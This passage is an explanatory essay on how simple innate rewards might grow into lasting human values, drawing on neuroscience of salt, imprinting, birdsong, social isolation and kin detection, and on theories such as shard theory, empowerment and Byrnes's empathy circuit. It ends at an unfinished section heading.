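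Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that rats' dopamine neurons fired below their normal rate when the animals tasted salt, but after sodium depletion the neurons fired strongly in response to salt, even more than for sugar. The researchers knew of no other food that can switch between punishing and rewarding an animal depending on what its body needs. The tongue also detects salt from birth, which provides a reliable training signal for a predictor of salt's taste, but there is no comparable sensor for death or honesty.

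### Errors, changes and disagreements

Cannell and Byrnes agreed in an online discussion that their accounts are close. Byrnes's predictor can do the matching that Cannell describes, with the detector supplying the training signal. The accounts differ more in how much influence the detector keeps and in what the brain learns from its mistakes.

Occasional random misfires do little harm in either account, because they will not consistently match any learned pattern. Regular mistakes are more serious. If cows always set off the chick's detector, for example, a predictor that learns to reproduce the detector's signal will respond to cows as well as to the mother, because both reliably precede the signal. Under proxy matching, the brain keeps only the pattern that fits best, so cows lose their influence once it selects the mother pattern. But if the chick mostly sees cows, its brain will select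 the cow pattern instead.

Byrnes's account seems more realistic for fears. The spider detector he describes also responds to centipedes and harmless spiders, and misses a dangerous spider that keeps still. It keeps working throughout life, so an adult who knows that centipedes are harmless can still be startled by one. This should not happen if a learned concept had completely replaced the detector.

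Byrnes's proposal for imprinting is closer to Cannell's takeover. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) describes a predictor for "mommy" that learns only during a critical period, which Byrnes puts at 13 to 16 hours after a gosling hatches. After that, the supervisor always reports zero error, so the predictor keeps what it has learned. Its output can reward the gosling for being near its mother and for planning to reach her. Byrnes says that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply, and the chick experiments suggest that learning ends less abruptly. Chicks' preferences weakened when they saw a different object the next day, and chicks that had imprinted on a box or cylinder preferred it less after living with other chicks. Chicks can clearly revise an attachment after the first training session, although these results do not rule out a later freeze.

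Freezing the connection protects it from later misfires but creates a problem when the object of attachment changes. A parent who becomes attached to a baby must still recognise and love the child at fifteen, when almost every visible feature is different. A frozen predictor can manage this if the cortex keeps using many of the same neurons as it updates its concept of the child. The chicks that combined different views of a hen may have been doing something similar on a small scale. If the concept moves to different neurons, the old connection will no longer match it. A predictor that keeps learning can follow the change if its supervisor keeps supplying accurate information.

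The detector and the learned concept may also conflict. Once the takeover Cannell describes is complete, the concept determines the response. Byrnes uses young children's fear of strangers to illustrate a more flexible arrangement. A detector responds to an unfamiliar adult, the predictor makes no particular prediction, and the brainstem triggers fear by default. The predictor then learns to predict fear when that adult appears. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, other brainstem circuits reduce the fear, and the predictor learns to predict safety. On the next visit, the detector still responds to an adult, but the brainstem follows the predictor and the child stays calm.

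This arrangement lets experience overrule the detector without switching it off. It also means the brainstem needs a rule for when to follow the predictor. If it always followed it, a mistaken fear could last indefinitely, because the predicted reaction would keep confirming the prediction. Byrnes suggests that a long period of fear with no harm can break this loop, but he gives no formula for how long that should take.

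## How do repeated rewards become lasting values?

A learned fear of spiders stays close to the innate detector that trained it, because both respond to small crawling things. Other values end up much further from anything an innate circuit could detect. For example, a woman of seventy might plant a walnut tree, knowing that its best crops will come after her death. Sweetness, warmth and other innate rewards presumably helped make her care about trees, but she isn't planting this one to get any of them.

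Her case illustrates the dilemma de Font-Reaulx describes, since a reward simple enough to be innate seems too crude to be what she ultimately wants. He distinguishes nativism, the view that reward is the innate signal, from the goal-based view, which holds that reward is the achievement of acquired goals.

### Shard theory

In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, rewards are simple, but people are not ultimately trying to get them. A reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and those thoughts can be about anything. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens whatever she was thinking beforehand, such as a decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. She develops a friendship shard, a learned influence on her decisions that becomes active when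 the friend is nearby.

The theory could trace the walnut tree back to the woman's infancy like this:

1. As a newborn, she has reflexes and innate reward circuits, but the connections in her cortex are close to random. One day she gets a strawberry into her mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward. The overview *Shard Theory*, which uses a lollipop instead, suggests a simple rule for credit assignment: strengthen whatever brain activity differs from a moment ago. Here that includes the activity that moved her hand towards something red.
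2. By the age of three, she knows that strawberries grow behind the house. Rewards now strengthen thoughts such as going out to the garden. She has a strawberry shard, and the sight of the garden door can activate it.
3. By six, she can imagine what her actions will lead to, so her shards influence plans as well as movements. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. The strawberry shard bids for plans that she expects to end in strawberries. Another shard, which formed when she waited and got sweeter fruit, bids for leaving the pale ones alone. She settles on a plan that suits both and picks only the red ones.
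4. Over many summers, thoughts about watering and weeding come before all sorts of rewards, including fruit, warm sun and her father's praise. They form a shard that bids for plans in which the plants thrive, whether or not she will eat anything.
5. As an adult, she can think about her own motives, and her shards bid on plans that would change them. If she considers a job that would leave her no time or feeling for growing things, the gardening shard bids against it. She comes to think of herself as someone who leaves land better than she found it, and at seventy she plants the tree.

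In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope says he thinks the habits of thought we call values differ from our other habits of thought mainly in that we, and the people around us, endorse them. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript might happily take a pill that reversed this, but would want to remain a good person. Pope also thinks that values influence which plans occur to us. For example, someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building imagines firefighters carrying her out, not an explosion throwing her body out.

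If shard theory is right, people's values should be stronger in some settings than in others. Someone might be scrupulous about waste in her garden and careless about it at the office, even if she believes both kinds of waste do equal harm, because the rewards that shaped her concern all came in gardens. An agent with one overall aim would not behave like this unless it had made a mistake.

The idea of competing bids has some support from neuroscience. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions promote behaviours such as tracking prey or fleeing, and the striatum selects the one with the strongest signal. But a lamprey chooses between a few ready-made actions, which is much simpler than deciding whether to plant a tree that will outlive you.

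Critics complain that shard theory is too vague. Nobody has worked out how many neurons make up a shard, or developed mathematics to predict which shards a given history of rewards will produce. Almost any inconsistency in someone's behaviour could therefore count as evidence for the theory. Defenders reply that it at least narrows down what a desire might look like inside a brain or a trained network. That is a good reason to develop the theory further, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

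The theory also has to explain why a shard persists after its rewards stop, because under the prediction-error formula, the value of a fruit tree fades soon after it stops bearing fruit.

### When a means becomes an end

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews experiments on whether animals can come to want something for itself after learning that it leads to a reward. In one, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water, then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed it, though they should have lost interest if they had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar water.

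In an earlier experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the visual cue. They never got food after the tone. Once the food had lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone, so their response to the tone depended less on the food's value.

Rigoli concludes that cues like these have become ends. A more mundane explanation is that the animals were relying on outdated predictions. An animal updates its stored estimate of a cue's value only when it meets the cue again and finds out what follows. These animals had learned the tone's value while the food was still good, and nothing had happened since to correct it. Rigoli replies that planning treats the stored value as part of the reward function, so the cue counts as an end for as long as that value lasts.

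How long a learned value lasts seems to vary. The rats that Robinson and Berridge deprived of sodium changed their attitude to the salt lever at once. Cues also lose their power if they keep appearing without a reward. But other learned responses that have faded in this way often return in a new place or after a pause, which suggests that the brain suppresses the old value without erasing it. Rigoli notes that people mostly keep the ethical values they acquire by the end of adolescence, though this doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible.

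A visual cue is also much more concrete than a principle, but Rigoli suggests that people may generalise. Someone who has come to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents might infer that she values tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. This would help explain how, in the story of the walnut tree, liking particular gardens could lead to caring about land in general. Rigoli stresses that this idea is speculative.

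Rigoli also proposes that people can acquire an end without any reward, by adopting one they see someone else pursue. In a 1961 experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves later, although nobody had rewarded the adult. They may have adopted the adult's aim, or they may have just learned a new way to play. The evidence from adults is no clearer. In a 2004 study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it, whereas Rigoli's proposal requires the effect to occur with things people did not value before.

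### Distance to a goal

Juechems and Summerfield argue that a person's goals determine their rewards, which reverses the usual order. In answer to the reward paradox, they propose that people work out what their sensations are worth by comparing their current state with a desired one. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is how much closer it brings the person to a set point, but the set points can be learned ones, such as financial security, professional status or moral worth.

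One example is a student choosing a career. To find the most rewarding option, she would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. It is easier to decide to become a lawyer and then judge each step by whether it brings her closer. If she is ten steps from becoming a lawyer and passing an exam leaves nine, passing has a reward of 1, even if the exam was miserable and nobody pays her for it.

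On this view, the same thing should be worth less to a person as she approaches her goal, and she should stop when she gets there. Taxi drivers seem to do this with money. They tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when it would pay to keep driving.

Juechems and colleagues looked for the distance signal in the brain using a game about running a zoo. Players earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. A third lion would raise that to 3, but more elephants would add nothing. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Activity in a neighbouring area tracked the imbalance itself. The brain can evidently compute this kind of distance, but the game's rules made balance profitable, so the result doesn't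 show that people find it rewarding to approach goals they have set themselves.

The biggest problem for the goal-based view is that it is circular. If people choose goals for their rewards, and reward is just progress towards a goal, then the view can't explain how they choose their first goal. Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people set goals. They suggest that basic needs lead to simple goals, which lead to more complex ones, and that friends and advertising also influence people's goals. If goals develop from basic needs, law school is a means to something else, such as an income. To explain why a lawyer still cares about justice after making her fortune, they would also need a way for means to become ends, such as the one Rigoli describes.

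Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied how a new goal starts to work as a reward. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. A correct answer earned a point in some rounds and, in others, produced an abstract image that participants had just seen labelled "Goal". People could learn from the images, but not as well as from points, and they did worse as the number of different goal images in a round rose from one to four.

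A second experiment used eight geometric figures, half of them goals. In some rounds a single feature identified the goals (they might all be purple), while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The 51 participants learned better with the simple rule, although each figure appeared equally often in both kinds of round. Molinaro and Collins think that people first hold a goal in working memory, which takes effort, and with repetition compress it into a simple rule that long-term memory can store and apply automatically. This could be how a resolution becomes a habit. However, the experimenters chose the goals, and using purple shapes as feedback for a few minutes is very different from valuing them.

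Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, addresses the choice of goals directly. He imagines an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching whatever goal it has set itself, and that chooses the goal likely to bring the most positive prediction error. When the errors along the way are added up, with the usual discounting, each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except

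U = V − V̂

where V is the reward the agent will actually earn on average by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate. With invented numbers, a pianist's options might look like this:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piece she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A new piece within her reach | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A concerto far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses the new piece. To explain how she can expect a pleasant surprise without raising her estimate straight away, Gershman has to assume that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, in the meantime.

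The theory predicts that people will seek challenges they can just barely meet and lose interest once they have met them. Children at play behave rather like this. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy one when an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to make a game of it.

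People do not give up love or honesty once they have mastered them, so losing interest is a poor model for these values. To address this, Gershman combines ordinary value, V, with surprise, U, in the formula αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the mastered piece keeps a score of 0.27. But V measures only how surely and how soon the agent will reach its goal, so this term favours easy goals over important ones. The theory seems better suited to hobbies than to lasting values.

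### Reward as evidence

People often talk as if they were finding out what they value. Someone might say that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer but was only following a social script. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks seriously and propose that people have beliefs about their own values, and that rewards are evidence for or against those beliefs.

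In the paper's example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys the taste, so he concludes that escamoles are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his opinion. Then someone tells him that they are very healthy. He already values health, so his opinion rises again without any new reward. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, and he partly reverses the earlier drop.

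The last step is a standard form of probabilistic reasoning called explaining away. Suppose he starts out 30% confident that eating escamoles goes against his values. If it does, he is certain to feel disgust, and if it doesn't, he thinks the chance is only 5%. Feeling disgust should then raise his confidence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 90%. When he realises that an automatic aversion to insects would produce disgust 80% of the time even if eating them didn't go against his values, his confidence should fall to about 35%.

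This prediction is distinctive because, if rewards merely strengthened or weakened the thoughts that came before them, his beliefs about what caused the disgust wouldn't change its effect, although other shards might later override it. If rewards are evidence, learning the cause should change their effect immediately. De Font-Reaulx, who defends a similar view, adds that this gives people a reason not to trigger the signal artificially.

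If rewards are evidence, they must be evidence of something. De Font-Reaulx calls this "basic value" and argues that it need not exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who devotes his life to holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing in the world is holy, so the theory doesn't depend on objective moral facts. But it doesn't explain why Kurt's mind aims at holiness and someone else's at fairness. Wentworth and Lorell describe values as a high-level structure inside the mind, but if rewards only help people discover that structure, something else must have built it. Their account is better at explaining how people change their minds about what they want than how they came to want it.

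### Empowerment

Jacob Cannell escapes the dilemma by proposing an innate drive that is simple and abstract at the same time. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he points out that reproduction is too far off for a newborn brain to plan for. Having more control over the future, however, helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this control empowerment, and define it as

E = max I(A; S′)

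Here A is the agent's sequence of actions and S′ is the resulting state of the world. I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions give about that state, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a fully predictable world, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A toddler who can reach four places in a playpen has 2 bits of empowerment. If someone opens the gate and she can reach 32 places, she has 5 bits.

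Cannell argues that the desire for wealth, knowledge and status follows from this drive, as do curiosity and much of what people find fun. Anyone who understands what money can do will see that it increases their options, so genes would not have to locate the concept of money in the brain. The brain would still need a way to estimate those options from its learned model of the world.

Some technical objections have fairly simple answers. An early definition measured control over what the agent sees, so standing in front of a mirror would score very well. Measuring control over the state of the world avoids this. Another objection is that some short string of characters would give anyone who typed it billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat everyone as rich. Cannell would count only the actions that an agent could feasibly work out.

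If Cannell is right, people should want options that have never brought them any reward and that they don't intend to use. Shard theory predicts this only if similar options have brought reward before. But many of the things people value most reduce their options. Someone who marries or makes a promise gives up some freedom on purpose. The woman with the walnut tree will be dead by the time it bears its best crops, so those crops can't give her more options. Cannell accepts that empowerment doesn't explain every value, and he makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the love and empathy that lead people to increase the options of others. Those exceptions cover much of what made human values puzzling.

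### A song learned from a father

Birdsong is the best-studied case of a brain rewarding itself for meeting a standard it has learned. A young male zebra finch usually copies his father's song. Even alone in a cage, he babbles and sings for about three months until he can imitate it, as Jesse Goldberg explains in Vice's *The Neurochemical Feedback Loop That Keeps Birds in Tune*. He may practise 10,000 times a day with no obvious external reward, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation*.

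In 2016 Goldberg, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues tested whether dopamine responds to the quality of a finch's singing. While adult birds sang, the team sometimes played a sound over a particular syllable, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves sing it wrong. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the birds had come to expect a distortion that didn't happen.

Two papers in *Nature* then followed young birds during ordinary practice. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine rose when an attempt was closer than recent ones to the song the bird would sing as an adult, and fell when it was further away. Adrienne Fairhall, one of the researchers, says in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) that the song then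 changed in the direction the dopamine indicated. The signal also depended on a series of past attempts. For example, an attempt 8 units from the target is an improvement for a bird whose recent attempts were typically 10 units away, but it is worse than usual once he typically gets within 5.

Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) also found that dopamine tracked the quality of young birds' singing, in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*. Learning also requires another signalling chemical, acetylcholine. But only dopamine carries information about how good the song was, according to a summary by Richard Mooney, one of the researchers, for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre.

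These results fit the goal-based view best, since the signal depends on progress towards a learned target. Shard theory can accommodate them by treating the comparison with the memorised song as part of the innate reward circuitry, but it did not predict them. Empowerment does not seem to explain them, because a finch alone in a cage gains no options by sounding like his father. The experiments didn't test whether birds discount a reward when they know its cause, so the results have little bearing on the idea that reward is evidence.

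However, the support for the goal-based view is limited. A finch inherits circuitry for learning a song and comparing his own singing with it. He doesn't choose his target the way a student chooses a career, and nothing suggests that he could use this circuitry to pursue some other goal.

The father's song may also be rewarding before the young bird tries to copy it. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) gave young males two keys, one more likely to play the father's song and the other a familiar neighbour's. Early in learning, the birds preferred their fathers' songs, and those with stronger preferences later produced better copies. The song a bird likes to hear apparently becomes the standard for his own singing.

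Even after a bird has mastered a song, its singing can deteriorate without continued dopamine signals. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, blocked these signals in adult finches at the moments when the birds began a sequence of song. Their singing gradually and severely deteriorated. The birds may have been losing their standard for how the song should sound, or they may have still remembered it but no longer been able to produce the song.

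## How could simple rewards make people care about one another?

People care how others feel, although no sense organ detects a friend's happiness. A young zebra finch learns what to aim for from his father, but nothing suggests that he cares how his father feels. Jacob Cannell derives most human values from a drive for control over the future, but he makes an exception for love and empathy. Wanting company, however, may depend on something much easier to detect than another person's feelings.

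### Touch and the need for company

In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one provided milk. If they had become attached to whatever fed them, they should have preferred the wire one, so softness seems to have been rewarding in itself.

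Liu, Rahman and colleagues studied how a mouse's brain responds to isolation in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025). They kept female mice alone for up to five days and reunited them with a former cage-mate for ten minutes at a time. In most of the six strains they tested, mice interacted more after isolation, and longer isolation had a larger effect. The extra interest faded during the reunion, much as thirst fades with drinking. A strain called FVB reacted most strongly, so the team used it for the remaining experiments.

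The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group was active when a mouse was alone and became less active when a companion arrived. The other became active during the reunion. When the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons, mice that already had company sought more contact. Mice also avoided the chamber where the light came on, so the activity is probably unpleasant. Activating the reunion neurons made mice less eager for contact after isolation, and mice preferred the chamber where these neurons were activated. Both groups connect to the midbrain's dopamine area, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when mice met again. Company after isolation therefore resembles a homeostatic reward, like water for a thirsty animal.

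Mice seem to judge whether they have company mainly by touch. In one test, a perforated divider separated a mouse from her siblings for three days. She could hear and smell them, but at the reunion she sought as much contact as a mouse that had been completely alone. Soft cloth can partly satisfy the need for company, as a sweetener can satisfy a taste for sugar. Isolated mice preferred a plastic tunnel lined with cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they were less interested in a companion. Thirty trips through the bare tunnel made no difference. While a mouse was in the cloth tunnel, more than 90% of its isolation neurons became less active, and about 35% of its reunion neurons became more active.

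These results come from females of one unusually sensitive strain, and mice of a common laboratory strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Like the *Nature* study, *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* identifies preoptic neurons that promote social contact in mice. Temporarily silencing these neurons made isolated females investigate others less, but destroying them did not, so other neurons may be able to take over their role. People may have a similar craving. Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction* reports that when volunteers who had gone without company saw pictures of people laughing together, the pictures activated the same dopamine-rich area that pictures of food activate in people who are fasting.

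### Who counts as a sibling?

A need that cloth can partly satisfy isn't directed at any particular person, but people care more about a brother or sister than about a stranger. Natural selection favours helping close relatives and avoiding them as mates. Nobody can perceive shared genes, so the brain would need other evidence of kinship.

In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that people unconsciously use two cues to identify siblings. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, who is then almost certainly a sibling. A younger child wasn't there for the older one's infancy, so she has to rely on how many years they have lived together. They proposed that the brain combines these cues into an estimate of relatedness, the "kinship index", and that a higher estimate makes people more willing to help the other person and more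 averse to having sex with them.

The researchers tested this with surveys of more than 600 people. To measure altruism, they added the number of favours a person had done for a sibling in the past month to a rating, from 0 to 6, of the person's willingness to give that sibling a kidney. To measure moral views, they had people rank 19 wrongs, which included sex and marriage between a brother and sister. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with years of shared childhood residence:

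| Measure | Correlation without the newborn cue | Correlation with the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranked) | 0.33 | −0.10 |

The surveys counted the newborn cue as present if someone had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother, but didn't ask what people remembered seeing. People with this cue were more altruistic on average, however long they had lived with the sibling. Those without it reached about the same level after 14 to 18 years together. A correlation of 0.41 means years together account for about 17% of the variation in altruism, so most of it has other causes.

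Two results count against the explanation that stable or traditional families might both keep siblings together for longer and teach them to be generous and to disapprove of incest. First, years together did not predict how generous people thought they were in general. Second, opposition to incest rose with years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with years spent with one of the same sex. The second result is less secure because *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the reverse pattern, in a sample too small for the researchers to explore why.

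If people rely on such cues, they should sometimes treat unrelated people as siblings. Among 22 pairs in which the younger person knew that the older one was a step- or adoptive sibling, years together still correlated with altruism (0.38). *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) discusses two larger cases. Unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim helped one another more and rarely married each other. In Taiwan, some families adopted infant girls as future brides for their sons, and these marriages produced fewer children than others. The kibbutz evidence is disputed because many people who grew up there later told interviewers that they had felt attracted to their peers. People could also make the opposite mistake and treat siblings as unrelated, because siblings who grow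 up apart have neither cue.

In six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, Sznycer and colleagues found evidence that both cues affect altruism. A father's association with a newborn had no effect.

Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cues outweigh people's conscious beliefs about their relatives. Their figures support this better for incest than for altruism. Among younger siblings, beliefs about relatedness no longer predicted aversion to incest after controlling for years spent living together, but they still predicted altruism, with a correlation of 0.29. Controlling for beliefs instead reduced the correlation between years together and altruism to 0.12. What people learn about their families from others therefore seems to affect whom they help, alongside any innate cues.

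### How another person's feelings could become rewarding

Kinship cues may help explain whom people care about, but caring about someone also means wanting them to feel good. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes proposes a brain circuit that could produce this desire. Suppose Tom sees his friend Ana shut her fingers in a car door.

1. Innate detectors respond to Ana's face and voice. They switch on a signal in Tom's Steering Subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species. A short-term predictor learns to switch on the flag when Tom merely thinks about Ana.
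2. The flag briefly turns Tom's attention away from his own bodily sensations. Normally, the parts of his cortex that represent feelings have to match what his body is sensing. For a fraction of a second they can instead settle on whatever fits the rest of his thoughts, which are about Ana. He understands what the door did to her, so the pattern that represents pain becomes active.
3. Another short-term predictor has learned from Tom's own injuries that this pattern goes with displeasure. It now signals displeasure, although Tom is unhurt. It learns only while he is attending to his own body, so this episode does not teach it that the pattern was a false alarm.
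4. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as Ana's.
5. A separate signal reflects whether Tom regards Ana as a friend or an enemy. If she is a friend, her displeasure produces a negative reward. If she is an enemy, it produces a positive one.

Byrnes also thinks the reward is larger when more seems to be at stake, which the brain registers as physiological arousal. He presents the circuit in diagrams, but a rough formula would be

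r = a × f × p

where a is arousal, from 0 to 1, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and p is the other person's apparent feeling, from −1 for displeasure to 1 for pleasure. If a is 0.5 and p is −1, a friend with f = 0.8 gives Tom a reward of −0.4. An enemy with f = −0.8 gives him +0.4. The same circuit would therefore produce compassion for friends and pleasure in the misfortunes of enemies.

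The third step has to separate Ana's feelings from Tom's feelings about her. If Tom had a bullying boss, a predictor that used sight as its context would learn to signal stress whenever she approached. But the predictor in step 3 uses represented feelings as its context, so it would respond to whether the boss herself seemed stressed. Byrnes thinks innate circuits can respond to another person's feelings in this way, but not directly to what that person sees or thinks. If Tom imagines that Ana is looking at a saxophone, his Steering Subsystem can't use this information because it has no representation of saxophones, whereas it already has signals for pain and arousal.

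In Byrnes's account, other instincts do most of the friend-or-enemy calculation. One factor might be whether good things happen when someone is around, so a person who brings food to a hungry child would come to count as a friend. The kinship index would be another natural input.

If the proposal is right, concern for absent friends doesn't fade the way the value of a fruit tree fades once it stops bearing fruit, because the predictor behind the flag learns only when people are present. Byrnes gives an extreme example in *Reward Function Design*. A supernatural being offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Nobody will ever know, and the aliens have no faces for his innate detectors to recognise. He would still refuse because, in his account, the thought of their suffering is itself a punishment, as immediate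 as stubbing a toe.

A punishment for thinking about suffering could also teach people not to think about it. If reading about a famine is painful, turning the page brings relief, and reinforcement should strengthen the habit of turning it. People do sometimes avoid such thoughts, so the circuit can explain some indifference as well as some compassion. But it doesn't explain what keeps a compassionate person's attention on the victims.

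### From sympathy to approval

Byrnes traces the desire for approval to the same circuit. The circuit responds strongly when Ana looks Tom in the eye or calls his name. At such moments she is thinking about him, so any pleasure or displeasure she feels is probably about him. Tom gets a reward when she seems pleased, and credit assignment strengthens whatever he did to please her. Over many encounters, he comes to want Ana to be pleased with him as well as pleased in general.

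Byrnes uses one circuit to explain both compassion and the desire for approval, yet people who crave approval are not always compassionate. He suggests that people differ in when the circuit is active. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly reacts to a voice across the room will get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will learn to seek admiration more than to relieve distress. Byrnes therefore predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

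He once thought that people care most about approval from those they admire. He now emphasises how much seems to be at stake, which would explain why people care about the opinion of a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old son worked hard to impress his parents but was indifferent to a four-year-old who idolised him.

Imagined approval may give a weaker version of the same reward. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can put on a pair at home, picture their reaction and feel a little pride. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine approval in this way as many as 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. If so, approval could influence what people do when they are alone, and pride could help explain why they follow social rules that nobody is enforcing.

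### Which parts are speculative?

Byrnes is much less sure of his account of compassion and approval than of the innate detectors and short-term predictors it relies on. He calls it speculative and "oversimplified at best". His May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the whole proposal as a sketch.

Experiments on rats provide some indirect support. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are friendly towards it, and they will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat. Byrnes points out that neither result requires a rat to represent another's feelings. A happy rat might make a particular squeak, for example, and other rats might find that sound innately rewarding.

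A more direct test would be to find the neurons of an innate detector for other members of the species, such as a face detector, trace where they send their signals, and check whether each destination behaves like the flag. Byrnes's best guess is that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found their isolation and reunion neurons. But those neurons probably aren't the flag. The mice behind the divider still needed company even though they could hear and smell their siblings, which should have switched on a general signal for company.

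The starting point of the test is also uncertain, because the midbrain's fast responses to faces depend on the cortex, at least in adult monkeys. Byrnes expects a complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain within years, and he thinks it would help researchers find the circuits.

### When the caregiver leaves

A child who behaves well only for her parents' approval might stop when they are no longer there to give it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated this problem in *Value Internalization* with a learner that moved around a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward subtracted 0.045 from the learner's reward, and a caregiver added 0.4 when it reached the square. Reaching the square in four steps therefore gave a total reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver present, but −0.18 without.

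After 6,000 rounds of 20 steps, the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent soon stopped reaching the square, because the journey now had only costs. A second agent had an additional network that had learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver left, this network supplied the reward instead:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

U is the agent's total reward on a step, Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The second agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

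Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network only on rewards received while the caregiver was present. If training had continued in her absence, the network would have learned to predict no reward.

The internal reward also helped agents adapt to harder grids. After training with one obstacle, agents moved to grids with five, where the caregiver never appeared. Those that could learn from their internal reward did better than agents that could no longer learn, and nearly as well as agents that still received the caregiver's rewards. Predicting whether a single action will earn praise is easier than planning a whole route, so the predictions can still be useful on a new grid even if the old routes no longer work.

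When the researchers trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. The network was a proxy for the caregiver's judgement, and the agent had learned to walk in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. Each doubling of the number of rewards from the caregiver reduced the network's error about tenfold.

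In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the square. The learner could carry the boulder away, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player arrived. After the caregiver left, the ordinary agent stopped helping, but the agent with the internal reward kept helping in new grids. This second agent had no representation of the other player's feelings, so approval can apparently produce lasting helpfulness without sympathy.

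However, this caregiver rewarded exactly the right outcome. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it would be more natural to praise a helper for moving the boulder, since her part is then over. If praised then, their agent would have taken moving boulders to be the goal. A child can usually work out why someone is praising her, but the agent lacked the abilities this requires. The researchers also took the value of approval for granted by adding the caregiver's number directly to the agent's reward. A real child must first find a smile or a kind word rewarding, and Byrnes's circuit is one proposal for how that happens.

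### Culture and imitation

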